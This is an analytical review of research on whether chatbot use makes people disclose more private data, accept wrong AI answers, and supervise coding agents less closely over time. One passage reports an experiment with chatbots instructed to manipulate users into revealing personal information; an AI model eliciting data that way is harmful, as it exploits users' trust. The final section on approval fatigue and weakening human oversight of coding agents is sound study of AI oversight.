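The experiments don't show how people come to talk to a chatbot about themselves in everyday life, because the participants had agreed to do so from the start. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected diaries and chats from 24 people who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and then interviewed them. Nine had started with other uses and drifted into emotional support, in one case "accidentally". Eleven described a later stage of habitual use and emotional closeness. One of them said that, after six months, starting a conversation "kind of happens automatically".

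These accounts are the best match so far for a lesson that people learn through use without being taught, but they are recollections by people who had kept using the chatbot.

Seventeen of the 24 said that a chatbot felt safer or more private than a person, mainly because it would not judge them or pass on what they said. Only six worried about losing control of their data. They seem to have been comparing the chatbot with a friend who might gossip. The chatbot does well in that comparison, which leaves out the company's employees and future owners. This would make people more open without their caution fading, because they would be guarding against gossip rather than loss of control over their data.

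The interviews, however, offer evidence against the claim that users learn to defer to the chatbot. Twenty-one people stressed that they were in control of the conversation, and most said they judged the replies for themselves. Eleven had come to trust the chatbot partly by checking what it told them, for example against what a doctor had said. But people may overstate how critical they are, and those who check a chatbot's answers in the first month may no longer do so by the sixth.

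The chats also suggest a cause of disclosure that doesn't depend on learning. In 42 of the 75 conversations, the chatbot asked a personal question within its first three messages, and such questions can draw out private details even on the first day. The DeepMind researchers had instructed their chatbots to avoid leading questions and not to ask something in every reply. After a pilot in which the model sometimes heightened the emotional tone, they told it not to do that either. Commercial chatbots without such instructions may elicit more personal details.

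### From five days to a year

The daily increase in disclosures in the DeepMind experiment cannot continue for long. At 0.156 more per session, someone who used the chatbot every day would make about 4.5 more disclosures per conversation after a month and 57 more after a year. Five days are too few to show when the increase would slow down. If each day's increase were a fifth smaller than the one before, for example, the total increase would level off at about 1.1 disclosures per conversation.

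Even so, one extra disclosure a day would come to 365 a year, and a company that stores them all can combine them. The risk depends on their content, since a year of opinions about how friends should behave is less sensitive than a year of details about a custody dispute. Many later disclosures would also repeat earlier ones.

The longest follow-up shows no sign of a continuing rise. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Participants rated three statements about how easily they opened up to chatbots. The average was 5.07 on a seven-point scale in the first survey and 4.92 in the second, among the 331 people who still used chatbots.

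This doesn't rule out learning in the first weeks of use, because everyone in the first survey had already used Character.AI for more than a month, and half for more than a year. Dropout may also have lowered the second average, because 63 per cent of the original sample did not return, and heavy users were less likely to return than light users.

Zhang and colleagues also compared individuals. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start disclosed more a year later, even after the researchers accounted for their initial openness. An increase of one standard deviation in early use was associated with 0.28 standard deviations more disclosure later. Use may have made people more open, or people who were already becoming attached to chatbots may have spent more time with them.

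## Shared chats and when people reveal private details

Chatbot users have published many thousands of conversations on the open web, often by accident. These chats show what people type when no researcher has asked them to. In the largest study of them, most of the private details in long conversations came near the end, and the researchers suggested that users may become less cautious as they go on. But there are simpler explanations, and people's complete chat histories show no similar rise near the end.

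### How shared chats reached search engines

A share link opens a public web page with a transcript of the conversation. A search engine can list that page if it finds the link elsewhere on the web. Someone who sends the link to a colleague may still think of it as private, because the address is hard to guess. Google was already listing shared conversations from Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, in 2023, as Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) note in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*.

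OpenAI went further by letting ChatGPT users who shared a conversation tick a box to make it searchable. The prompt explained that this allowed chats "to be shown in web searches", according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*. In the summer of 2025, the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's results, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Several contained details that could help identify the user, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI then removed the option. Its security chief said the feature had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things", in a statement that Search Engine Land reproduced.

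Many of these users were surprised even though they had taken two deliberate steps, and nobody seems to have asked them why. Windows Central suggests that some had got used to ticking boxes without reading the text, as people do when notices become routine. Others may have read it and assumed that nobody would search for their chat.

Claude had a similar problem in July 2026, though it had no such box. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reports finding business plans and a clinical trial planning document among the documents and apps that people had made with Claude and shared by link. Anthropic replied that it doesn't give search engines a list of shared pages, and that search engines can find a page only after someone posts its link where they can see it, such as on a forum.

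### How the researchers looked for private details

*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100,342 shared conversations, collected in August 2025 from search engines and from web archives, which can keep a page after Google has dropped it. Of these, 87,035 came from ChatGPT, 10,736 from Gemini and 2,571 from Microsoft's Copilot. The analysis covered only the users' side of each conversation.

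They looked for private details in two stages. First, a program searched for text with a fixed format, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and replaced each item with a coded placeholder that showed its type. Then a language model running on the researchers' own computer looked for details that have no fixed format, such as a mention of an illness. The model assigned each finding to one or more of 44 types and scored how sensitive it was, how easily it could identify someone, and whether the user had given the actual information or only referred to it.

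Three experts checked 200 conversations, and the system agreed with their majority verdict on 77.5 per cent. It caught 69 of the 100 conversations in which the experts saw a privacy problem and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100. At that false-alarm rate, it would flag 14 per cent of a collection with no private details. It flagged only 8 per cent of the full collection, so the test sample must have been harder than average, and the error rates from that sample can't be used to correct the overall figure.

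That figure was 8,131 conversations, or 8.1 per cent. Location was the most common type of finding, but the system tended to over-report it. In the test sample, it found location details 24 times, while the experts found them about 12 times on average.

Much of the 8 per cent may consist of users referring to sensitive information without revealing it. Mollaeefar and colleagues rated 76 per cent of the findings as low risk, and their scoring rules allowed that rating only when the user had mentioned such information without giving it. If the model followed the rules, only the 2,231 high-risk and critical findings can include actual private details, about one for every 45 conversations.

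Even a high-risk finding could be harmless. In one of the researchers' examples, a user who wanted terms and conditions for a fitness business asked the chatbot what it needed to know, then answered each of its questions, ending with a business email address. The system rated this as high risk, although the user presumably wanted the address to appear on the finished page.

However, Mollaeefar and colleagues argue that 8 per cent is a lower bound, because people share only the chats they think suitable. *ShareChat* (2025), which describes another collection of public chats, makes the same point about self-selection. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 300 people and found personal data in 35 per cent of conversations. Their broader definition, which included such things as personal views and feelings, explains part of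 the gap between 8 and 35 per cent.

### Why long conversations contain more

Privacy risks appeared in 20 per cent of long conversations and about 8 per cent of short ones. In the 2,036 long conversations, users had typed or pasted more than 15,000 characters, and the researchers had to split the text into chunks for the model. The median conversation had 335 characters.

The rate was only 2.5 times as high in conversations about 45 times as long. If every 335 characters had an independent 8 per cent chance of containing a private detail, about 98 per cent of the long conversations would contain at least one. The actual figure of 20 per cent suggests that private details were much sparser in long conversations, perhaps because people had pasted in code or documents. This doesn't show that users were more careful in them, but the higher rate isn't evidence that they were less careful.

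The detection method may also have raised the rate. The model read each chunk separately, and a single finding flagged the whole conversation. If it raised a false alarm in 2 per cent of chunks, it would wrongly flag about 18 per cent of ten-chunk conversations.

### Why details come at the end

The timing is the stronger evidence for fading caution. The researchers divided each long conversation into quarters by counting the user's messages. The 407 long conversations with a privacy problem contained 1,182 findings. An even spread would have put about 25 per cent of these in each quarter.

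| Part of the conversation | All findings (%) | Low risk (%) | High risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 |
| Second quarter | 12.1 | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| Third quarter | 15.3 | 10.6 | 21.7 |
| Last quarter | 60.0 | 64.8 | 53.9 |

Mollaeefar and colleagues write that this "may indicate that users progressively lose privacy awareness". If caution faded steadily, we would expect a steady rise, but the overall figures barely change for the first three quarters and then jump. In the pop-up experiments, by contrast, people's attention fell fastest over the first few repetitions. Low-risk findings were also the most concentrated at the end, even though caution matters most for sensitive details. The high-risk findings fit the researchers' suggestion better, because they were already rising in the third quarter.

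The task could cause a late jump in disclosure without any change in the user. Someone working on a cover letter might spend twenty messages on its tone and structure, then supply their name, address and employment history so that the chatbot can write the final version. They might have given the same details in their first message if the task had required them then. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in more than half of conversations about drafting emails or searching for jobs, about the same share as in conversations about health. Mollaeefar and colleagues accept that the structure of tasks could explain their results equally well.

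People also choose when to end a chat and which chats to share. They often stop once they have what they came for, so any personal details the final version needs will appear near the end. They may also be more likely to share a chat that ends in a finished letter or plan than one they abandoned halfway, which would make finished chats over-represented in the collection.

Counting by messages may exaggerate the pattern too. A last message containing an entire CV counts as one message, just like "make it shorter", but it can produce several findings. The researchers' statistical test treated all 1,182 findings as independent, although they came from only 407 conversations. Conversations with few messages are also hard to divide evenly into quarters. If the researchers divided each message's number by the total, as they describe, the fourth and fifth messages of a five-message conversation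 both fall in the last quarter. An even spread would then put 40 per cent of findings there, not 25. This alone can't account for the full 60 per cent, but it makes the excess harder to measure.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

These causes are hard to separate in everyday chats. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Small Talk* that the length, topic and order of a natural conversation tend to vary together with how personal it is. An experiment could hold the task constant by having everyone ask a chatbot for help with the same letter, using a file that contains some details the letter needs and others it doesn't. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would first spend an hour with the chatbot on something impersonal. If long conversations make people less cautious, this half should paste in more of the unnecessary details.

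Researchers with access to private chats could run a rougher check by counting unnecessary details per thousand characters at each stage of a conversation. They would need to compare conversations about the same kind of task.

Researchers can already use complete chat histories to test whether people learn to disclose more over months of use. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete histories. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5 per cent contained personal information. On average, 52.2 per cent of these came in the first half of a person's history, whereas most should come in the second half if people learned to disclose more through use.

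This is fairly good evidence against a gradual increase, because it follows the same people from their first message and doesn't depend on what they chose to publish. It is weaker evidence of how sensitive the details were, since a mention of one's job counts as much as a diagnosis. Such a broad average could also hide learning in the first few days. The median user had sent 14 per cent of their messages before first revealing anything personal. That might reflect early caution, but someone who rarely mentions personal matters could take that long by chance.

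Karnam and colleagues seem to find the opposite. The share of their participants who disclosed personal data rose from 60–70 per cent early in the data to more than 90 per cent in 2025. But they tracked changes by calendar date rather than by each person's experience with ChatGPT, and they counted anyone who disclosed something at least once, so heavier use alone could raise the share. If one conversation in ten contains personal data, about 65 per cent of people who have 10 conversations in a month will disclose something, compared with 93 per cent of those who have 25. The participants also began to use ChatGPT for a wider range of topics, including health.

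The rise came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and a change of model can lead people to reveal more even if they haven't changed themselves. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 502 people, some of whom talked to chatbots instructed to draw out personal information. The largest of the three models used obtained significantly more than either of the smaller ones. Unlike ChatGPT, these chatbots were deliberately manipulative.

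### Students with and without a privacy panel

Nezhad and colleagues watched ten computer-science students disclose information in real time as they used a copy of ChatGPT's interface. The students did realistic tasks, such as summarising emails and finding information in a housing contract. The documents contained invented private details, many of which the tasks didn't require. The students thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers didn't tell them that the study was about privacy.

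In the first session, eight of the ten participants showed no sign of thinking about privacy and shared most of the private details. A ninth hardly used the chatbot. The tenth left out some details at first but no longer did so by the later tasks. This is a direct observation of a user becoming less cautious during use, but it concerns only one person, and the later tasks involved different material.

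One to four days later, the students did similar tasks with a privacy panel. When they tried to send a message containing a name, email or postal address, phone number, date of birth or social security number, the panel held the message back and highlighted these details. Students could remove each detail, replace it with a fake or make it less specific, or send the message unchanged.

The panel led eight of the ten students to anonymise details it flagged. Three anonymised all of them and five anonymised some. Of the other two, one sent everything unchanged, and the other, who hardly used the chatbot, ignored the panel. After seeing the panel at least once, four students also began deleting some details before they pressed "send". These four seem to have learned some caution from using the chatbot, contrary to the argument that chatbots teach users to give up personal data.

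Students mostly applied this caution only to the details the panel listed. The researchers designed the panel to miss some sensitive information, such as bank account numbers, and a note warned students that the list might be incomplete. Only one student searched for what it had missed. Four others noticed such details, or knew there might be some, and did nothing about them. One student switched off training and the chatbot's memory, then stopped anonymising because OpenAI had promised not to train on the data. Another said they would opt out of training but decided to stay in after reading the description taken from ChatGPT's own settings.

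The students' reasons suggest they had been concentrating on the task, not that they had stopped caring about privacy. They kept details they thought would improve the answer and removed others when this was easy. One student said they normally wouldn't anonymise anything but did here because it took only a click. If the students had come to see disclosure as harmless, a reminder should have made less difference. But they had all used ChatGPT for at least a year, and nobody knows whether they were more careful when they started.

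Ten students are too few to show how common any of this is. The students always used the panel second, so practice or suspicion about the study's purpose may explain part of the change. They also used it for only one session, which gave it little time to become routine.

### What people say they would share

Much of the evidence on disclosure comes from asking people what they would tell a chatbot. In *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) instead observed what 222 people revealed in an online experiment that varied how human-like the chatbot seemed. Earlier research had found that human-like features make people more willing to disclose by increasing trust and reducing worries about privacy.

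Actual disclosure didn't follow this pattern. Trusting the chatbot did not necessarily lead people to reveal more. A more human-like chatbot could feel socially closer, but it could also unsettle people by seeming almost human. People who worried more about privacy did disclose less, but this link was weaker for highly sensitive information. This may be because most people guard their most sensitive details however much they worry in general, or because they reveal them when they badly need help.

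The experiment did not follow people over time, so it can't show whether using chatbots changes what they disclose. It does suggest that researchers can't use surveys showing growing trust in chatbots as a substitute for records of what people type, even though trust and disclosure both rose from day to day in the separate five-day experiment.

Interviews also suggest that people can open up while staying cautious. Chiu and Foote (2026) spoke to 15 users of companion apps such as Replika. Many said they had gradually revealed more, though they still held some things back from the companies that run the apps. One talked to a companion about relationships and sex, but called these secrets "medium range" and kept the deepest ones private.

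## Wrong answers and how often people accept them

The second alleged lesson is that an assistant's answers need no checking. In two sets of experiments published in 2026, people with access to a chatbot often accepted its wrong answers, and their confidence rose. Both measured behavior in a single sitting, so neither can show that earlier use taught people to defer. Accepting an answer unchecked can also be reasonable, depending on how often the chatbot is wrong and how serious a mistake would be.

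### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Low cognitive reflection predicts honesty for men but not for women* (2018) describes the Cognitive Reflection Test as a set of questions with an intuitive answer that is wrong. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. A few seconds of arithmetic are enough to expose the mistake, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

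Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven adapted problems of this kind in three experiments with 1,372 participants. In the first, 359 people worked through the problems in a university laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 121 to work alone and gave the other 238 a ChatGPT window they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems, selected at random, and the intuitive wrong answer to the others. It included a short explanation with every answer.

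Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the problems. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result.

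### How many people the chatbot misled

Accounts of the research give either 80 or 73 per cent as the share of wrong answers that people accepted. The higher figure comes from the first experiment. The lower one, 73.2 per cent, pools all three experiments, including groups that had a time limit or earned a bonus. In 19.7 per cent of the pooled cases, people rejected the chatbot's answer and found the right one, and in the other 7.1 per cent they rejected it but still got the problem wrong. Shaw rounded up a little when he said "over 80%" in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*

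Both figures leave out the problems on which people never consulted the chatbot. If we include those, people in the first experiment consulted it and accepted its answer on about 42 per cent of the problems it was set to get wrong (0.528 × 0.798).

Many people who accepted a wrong answer would have given it anyway, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the intuitive one, and people working alone got 54 per cent of the problems wrong. The fall in correct answers, from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, shows the harm more clearly. If the chatbot made no difference when people didn't consult it, this fall of 14.3 percentage points amounts to about 27 points on the problems where they did (14.3 / 0.528). So roughly 27 of every 80 people who accepted a wrong answer would have solved the problem alone. The assumption is plausible, since people in the second experiment who hardly used the chatbot did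 about as well as people without one.

The choice of wrong answers also makes it hard to tell how much people thought before accepting them. Shaw and Nave count every accepted wrong answer as surrender, but they did not observe whether anyone checked. Someone could have worked on the bat-and-ball problem, arrived at 10 cents and then seen that the chatbot gave the same answer. That person got the arithmetic wrong but did not give up their own judgement. If the chatbot had answered 35 cents, the results would have separated these people from those who accept whatever they read.

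Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale. Some of this increase was justified, because the chatbot also raised accuracy across all problems, from 45.8 to about 51 per cent. But confidence rose by more than twice as much as accuracy. Confidence was also not significantly lower among people whose chatbot was wrong more often.

### Time limits, pay and feedback

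In the second experiment, 485 people did similar problems, and about half had only 30 seconds for each. Time pressure made people less accurate whether or not they had help. Under time pressure, those who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3 per cent of the problems when it was set to answer correctly and 12.1 per cent when it was set to answer wrongly.

The third experiment tested whether people would be more careful if mistakes mattered. Of 450 people recruited online, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2 per cent compared with 87.6 per cent), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong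 ones, not just more suspicious.

However, pay and feedback helped people at least as much when they had no chatbot. Everyone did one problem without the chatbot, and accuracy on it was 64.2 per cent with pay and feedback and 42.4 per cent without them. On problems the chatbot was set to get wrong, the figures were 45.5 and 30.7 per cent. Accuracy was therefore lower with a wrong chatbot than with no chatbot, by about 19 points when people had pay and feedback and 12 points when they didn't. The difference between these two drops could easily be chance, but there is no sign that pay and feedback made people immune to bad advice.

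Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so they could not tell which mattered more. The feedback would have shown people within a few problems that this chatbot was often wrong, whereas users of ordinary assistants seldom find out so quickly.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People can protect themselves from a wrong answer by admitting that they don't know the right one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less willing to admit this. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong. Participants could write "I don't know" or leave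 the answer blank. In some groups, they gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer, without AI (%) | Declined, with AI (%) | Correct, without AI (%) | Correct, with AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| Second | No | 44 | 3 | – | – |
| Third | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Third | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
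| Fourth | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| Fourth | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Fifth | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| Fifth | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

In the first four experiments, participants with AI could choose whether to ask for its answer. In the fifth, the answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines, and the results were much the same. Press figures for this research also need care. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* combines the fall from 44 to 3 per cent in the second experiment with confidence ratings from the third, in which far fewer people declined to answer.

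People have little reason not to guess when they lose nothing for a wrong answer. In the fourth experiment, participants with money at stake gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so they should have answered only when they were more likely to be right than wrong. Those with AI got 16 per cent of the questions right and 76 per cent wrong, losing an average of 36 cents over six questions. Those without AI lost about 3 cents. Both groups could have avoided any loss by declining every question.

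In the third experiment, AI raised average confidence from 37.7 to 73.5 on a 100-point scale among people with money at stake. Someone who thinks an answer has a 74 per cent chance of being right should give it. So these participants probably answered because they believed the AI, not because they had stopped caring whether they knew the answer.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain their results, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that and got no feedback. They might reasonably have expected an AI that can summarise a film to describe the characters' clothes correctly. Whether they trusted it too much depends on what they had reason to believe about it. As the researchers acknowledge, nobody has tested whether people become equally unwilling to say "I don't know" when the advice is usually right.

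The evidence is clearer that AI advice replaced some answers people would have gotten right on their own, because people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right.

### Access is not experience

Both teams assigned access to AI at random, so access clearly caused the changes. But this doesn't show that people had learned to defer by using AI. If people who had never used a chatbot accepted as many wrong answers as daily users, there would be no learned deference for a hidden curriculum to explain. Shaw and Nave describe their experiments as a "snapshot" and leave open whether trust grows or fades with experience.

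They did find that people who trusted AI more accepted more of its wrong answers. If using AI builds trust, it could also lead people to accept more wrong answers. But the researchers measured trust after the problems, so the session may have affected that trust, and people who trust AI may have been trusting before they used it.

To test whether people learn to stop checking answers, researchers could randomly assign one group to work with a reliable assistant for a month and another to do the same work without one, then show both groups the same planted errors. Until someone does this, the evidence on whether people change is limited to other sources, such as the small rise in willingness to act on advice over five days of conversations, or records of how programmers supervise coding agents over months.

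It would also help to know how people treat wrong answers from other sources. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. That comparison is not quite fair, because many people asked about the colour of a cartoon turtle have no estimate to start from. A study could make a closer comparison by showing some participants the same wrong answers and attributing them to a stranger or a website.

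### When checking is worth the trouble

Accepting an answer without checking it is not always a mistake. Nave made this point himself in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), saying that it makes sense to surrender to AI when it is right. The difficulty is that users must decide whether to check before they know whether it is right. A simple rule is to check if

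p × L × d > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from relying on a wrong answer, d is the chance that checking would catch the error, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose two friends ask a chatbot which film won an award in 1994. There is a 10 per cent chance that the answer is wrong, and a wrong answer would cause 50 cents' worth of embarrassment. Looking it up would catch 90 per cent of errors but take a minute, which they value at 30 cents. The expected benefit of checking is 0.1 × $0.50 × 0.9, or 4.5 cents, so checking isn't worth their time. Even if the chatbot were wrong half the time, the benefit would be 22.5 cents, still less than the value of the minute.

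Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a small child. The chatbot is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, but a wrong dose would do harm that the parent puts at $10,000. Reading the label would catch 95 per cent of errors, so checking has an expected benefit of $95. It takes two minutes, worth 60 cents, and would still be worthwhile if only one answer in 15,000 were wrong. Checking is therefore more worthwhile for the dose than for the film, even though the chatbot is wrong about the dose a tenth as often.

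Under this rule, Shaw and Nave's participants may also have been less careless than they seemed. Suppose that checking a problem took half a minute, worth 10 cents, and caught 90 per cent of errors. With a 20-cent bonus, someone who expected the chatbot to be wrong one time in twenty would gain less than 1 cent by checking. Even someone who knew that it was wrong half the time would gain only 9 cents, apart from a slightly better chance in the lottery. Participants who wanted to finish therefore had little reason to check, though people who enjoy solving problems still would.

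On this reasoning, feedback may have mattered more than pay, because it gave people a much higher and more accurate estimate of p. The film experiments had pay without feedback, and people with AI became only 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, pay and feedback together raised accuracy by about 15 points when the chatbot was set to be wrong. The tasks and payments also differed, so this comparison is only weak evidence that feedback mattered more.

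Checking shows users how reliable the assistant is, a benefit the rule leaves out. An occasional check can therefore be worthwhile even when the answer hardly matters. The rule also leaves out the risk that checking will lead someone to reject a correct answer.

### Trust learned on one model

A user's estimate of p may be accurate for one product and badly wrong for another. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests them on factual questions that they can answer or decline. Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly, not the share of its answers that are wrong.

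Suppose a bold model has a rate of 59 per cent on this test, a cautious model has a rate of 4 per cent, and each answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, the bold model would get about 24 wrong and decline 16, while the cautious model would get about 2 wrong and decline 38. About 28 per cent of the bold model's answers would be wrong, compared with less than 3 per cent of the cautious model's. Someone who had used only the cautious model could reasonably have learned that its answers are nearly always right. If they switched to the bold model and kept trusting answers as before, they would accept about ten times as many errors for the same number of answers. Everyday questions are probably easier than those in the test, so both error rates should be lower in practice.

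The rate can also change between versions of the same product. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it had fallen from 92 per cent for OpenAI's previous model to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Users who had learned caution from the older model might then have checked the newer one's answers more than they needed to.

A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much, since one that declined every question would score zero. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 per cent.

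Trust may also spread from one subject to another. Shaw suggested to The Capitol Forum that people who see AI do well at coding may start relying on it for questions about mental health, where its accuracy could be very different. The experiments didn't test whether this happens.

### Who checks, and when

Unlike the experiments above, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded whether people looked anything up as well as which answers they gave. Its 199 participants were asked six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more, press a button for a web search or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

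Most people treated all six questions alike: 82 visited ordinary web pages for every question and 63 for none. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether they looked. People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to look elsewhere, and those who thought a question was hard for a chatbot were somewhat more likely to search the web. That judgement was a poor guide, because it made them more likely to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

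Accuracy was not higher when people visited more web pages, but it was higher when they consulted more AI sources. One reason may be that the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a web search could easily confirm the error. In terms of the rule, d was low. Another AI model can be a useful check when it makes different mistakes. For example, Marcoccia and colleagues asked four models what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The correct answer is a Toyota Aygo, but one model answered a Fiat 500, another a scooter, another a Toyota Auris, and the fourth that she has no car of her own. Asking a second model would not have revealed the correct answer, but it would have given users a reason to doubt the first.

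Yazan and colleagues also tested whether a friendly tone makes people less careful. Some participants used a chatbot that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, while others got the same information in a neutral style. The friendly tone did not significantly affect whether people looked at other sources, but it roughly doubled their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 67 per cent.

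The researchers conclude that warmth increases overreliance, but their evidence is fairly weak. The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, although that result narrowly missed significance, so warmth may make people more inclined to agree with the chatbot whether or not it is right. When the chatbot was wrong, people using the warm version were not significantly less accurate than those using the neutral one, perhaps because some who rejected the neutral chatbot's answer chose another wrong option.

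The study also found no sign that participants stopped checking as they went along, since they were no less likely to visit web pages for the sixth question than for the first. But six questions without feedback left them little time to learn. They also earned a bonus for accuracy and knew that the extension was recording them, so they probably checked more than they would at home.

Frequent chatbot users tended to trust chatbots more (a correlation of 0.33) and to know more about them (0.41). When the chatbot was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more did worse, while people who knew more about them did better. Regular use could make people both more trusting and better at spotting errors, or chatbots may attract people who already had both traits.

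## Coding agents and checking over hundreds of sessions

Coding agents are AI systems that carry out programming tasks by themselves, for example by editing files and running commands. Records of their use show how closely programmers supervise them, so researchers can follow checking over months of real use. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, experienced users approve fewer actions by hand than new users do, but they interrupt the agent more often. They may have stopped checking or may check in a different way. It's unclear which, because the records don't show how many errors got past the users.

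### How an agent asks for permission

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug. The agent reads the code, then needs to edit a file and run some tests. In Manual mode, it stops before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network, and the programmer approves or rejects each one. Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* lists ways to reduce these approval requests. Users can press Shift+Tab to let the agent edit files without asking, write a rule that always allows certain commands, or start a session that skips nearly all requests.

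Many users want fewer approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, to the repeated clicking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on most plans would start in a mode where a second AI model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic now tells users that they needn't approve each step, so by Martin's definition this lesson is no longer hidden. But when Anthropic did its main study of experienced users, new users still had to turn the requests off themselves.

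### More automatic approval and more interruptions

That study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. The share rose gradually with experience and was over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

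Anthropic concludes that users changed their strategy, from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. If they had stopped paying attention, we would expect them to interrupt less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) also surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 57 per cent said they watch the output and intervene when needed.

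But more interruptions don't necessarily mean more vigilance. In Manual mode, users can stop a bad action by rejecting it, but once they turn off approval requests, they have to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people corrected the agent less often. Turns may also get longer when nobody has to approve each step. If the average turn grew from 5 actions to 15, for example, and the share of turns interrupted rose from 5 to 9 per cent, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.6 per 100 actions. People also interrupt for reasons other than mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent supplied corrections or missing technical context, and 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

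Wu and colleagues found little sign that developers compensate for giving agents more autonomy. Those who gave more tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they did not report using more safeguards. Careful review of the finished code did not go with careful approval either. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the others. Reviewing the code afterwards can sensibly replace some approvals, but it won't reveal that the agent read a password file while working.

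### Who reaches 750 sessions

Someone who signed up in late September would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February. The most experienced users in Anthropic's data are therefore a small and unusually active group, which makes a selection effect likely. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users always approve automatically, the other 80 never do, and nobody changes. Automatic approvers would still make up 40 per cent of the users who reach 750 sessions, double their original share, if they were 2.7 times as likely as the others to get there. That difference is plausible because people who don't have to approve each step can run more sessions.

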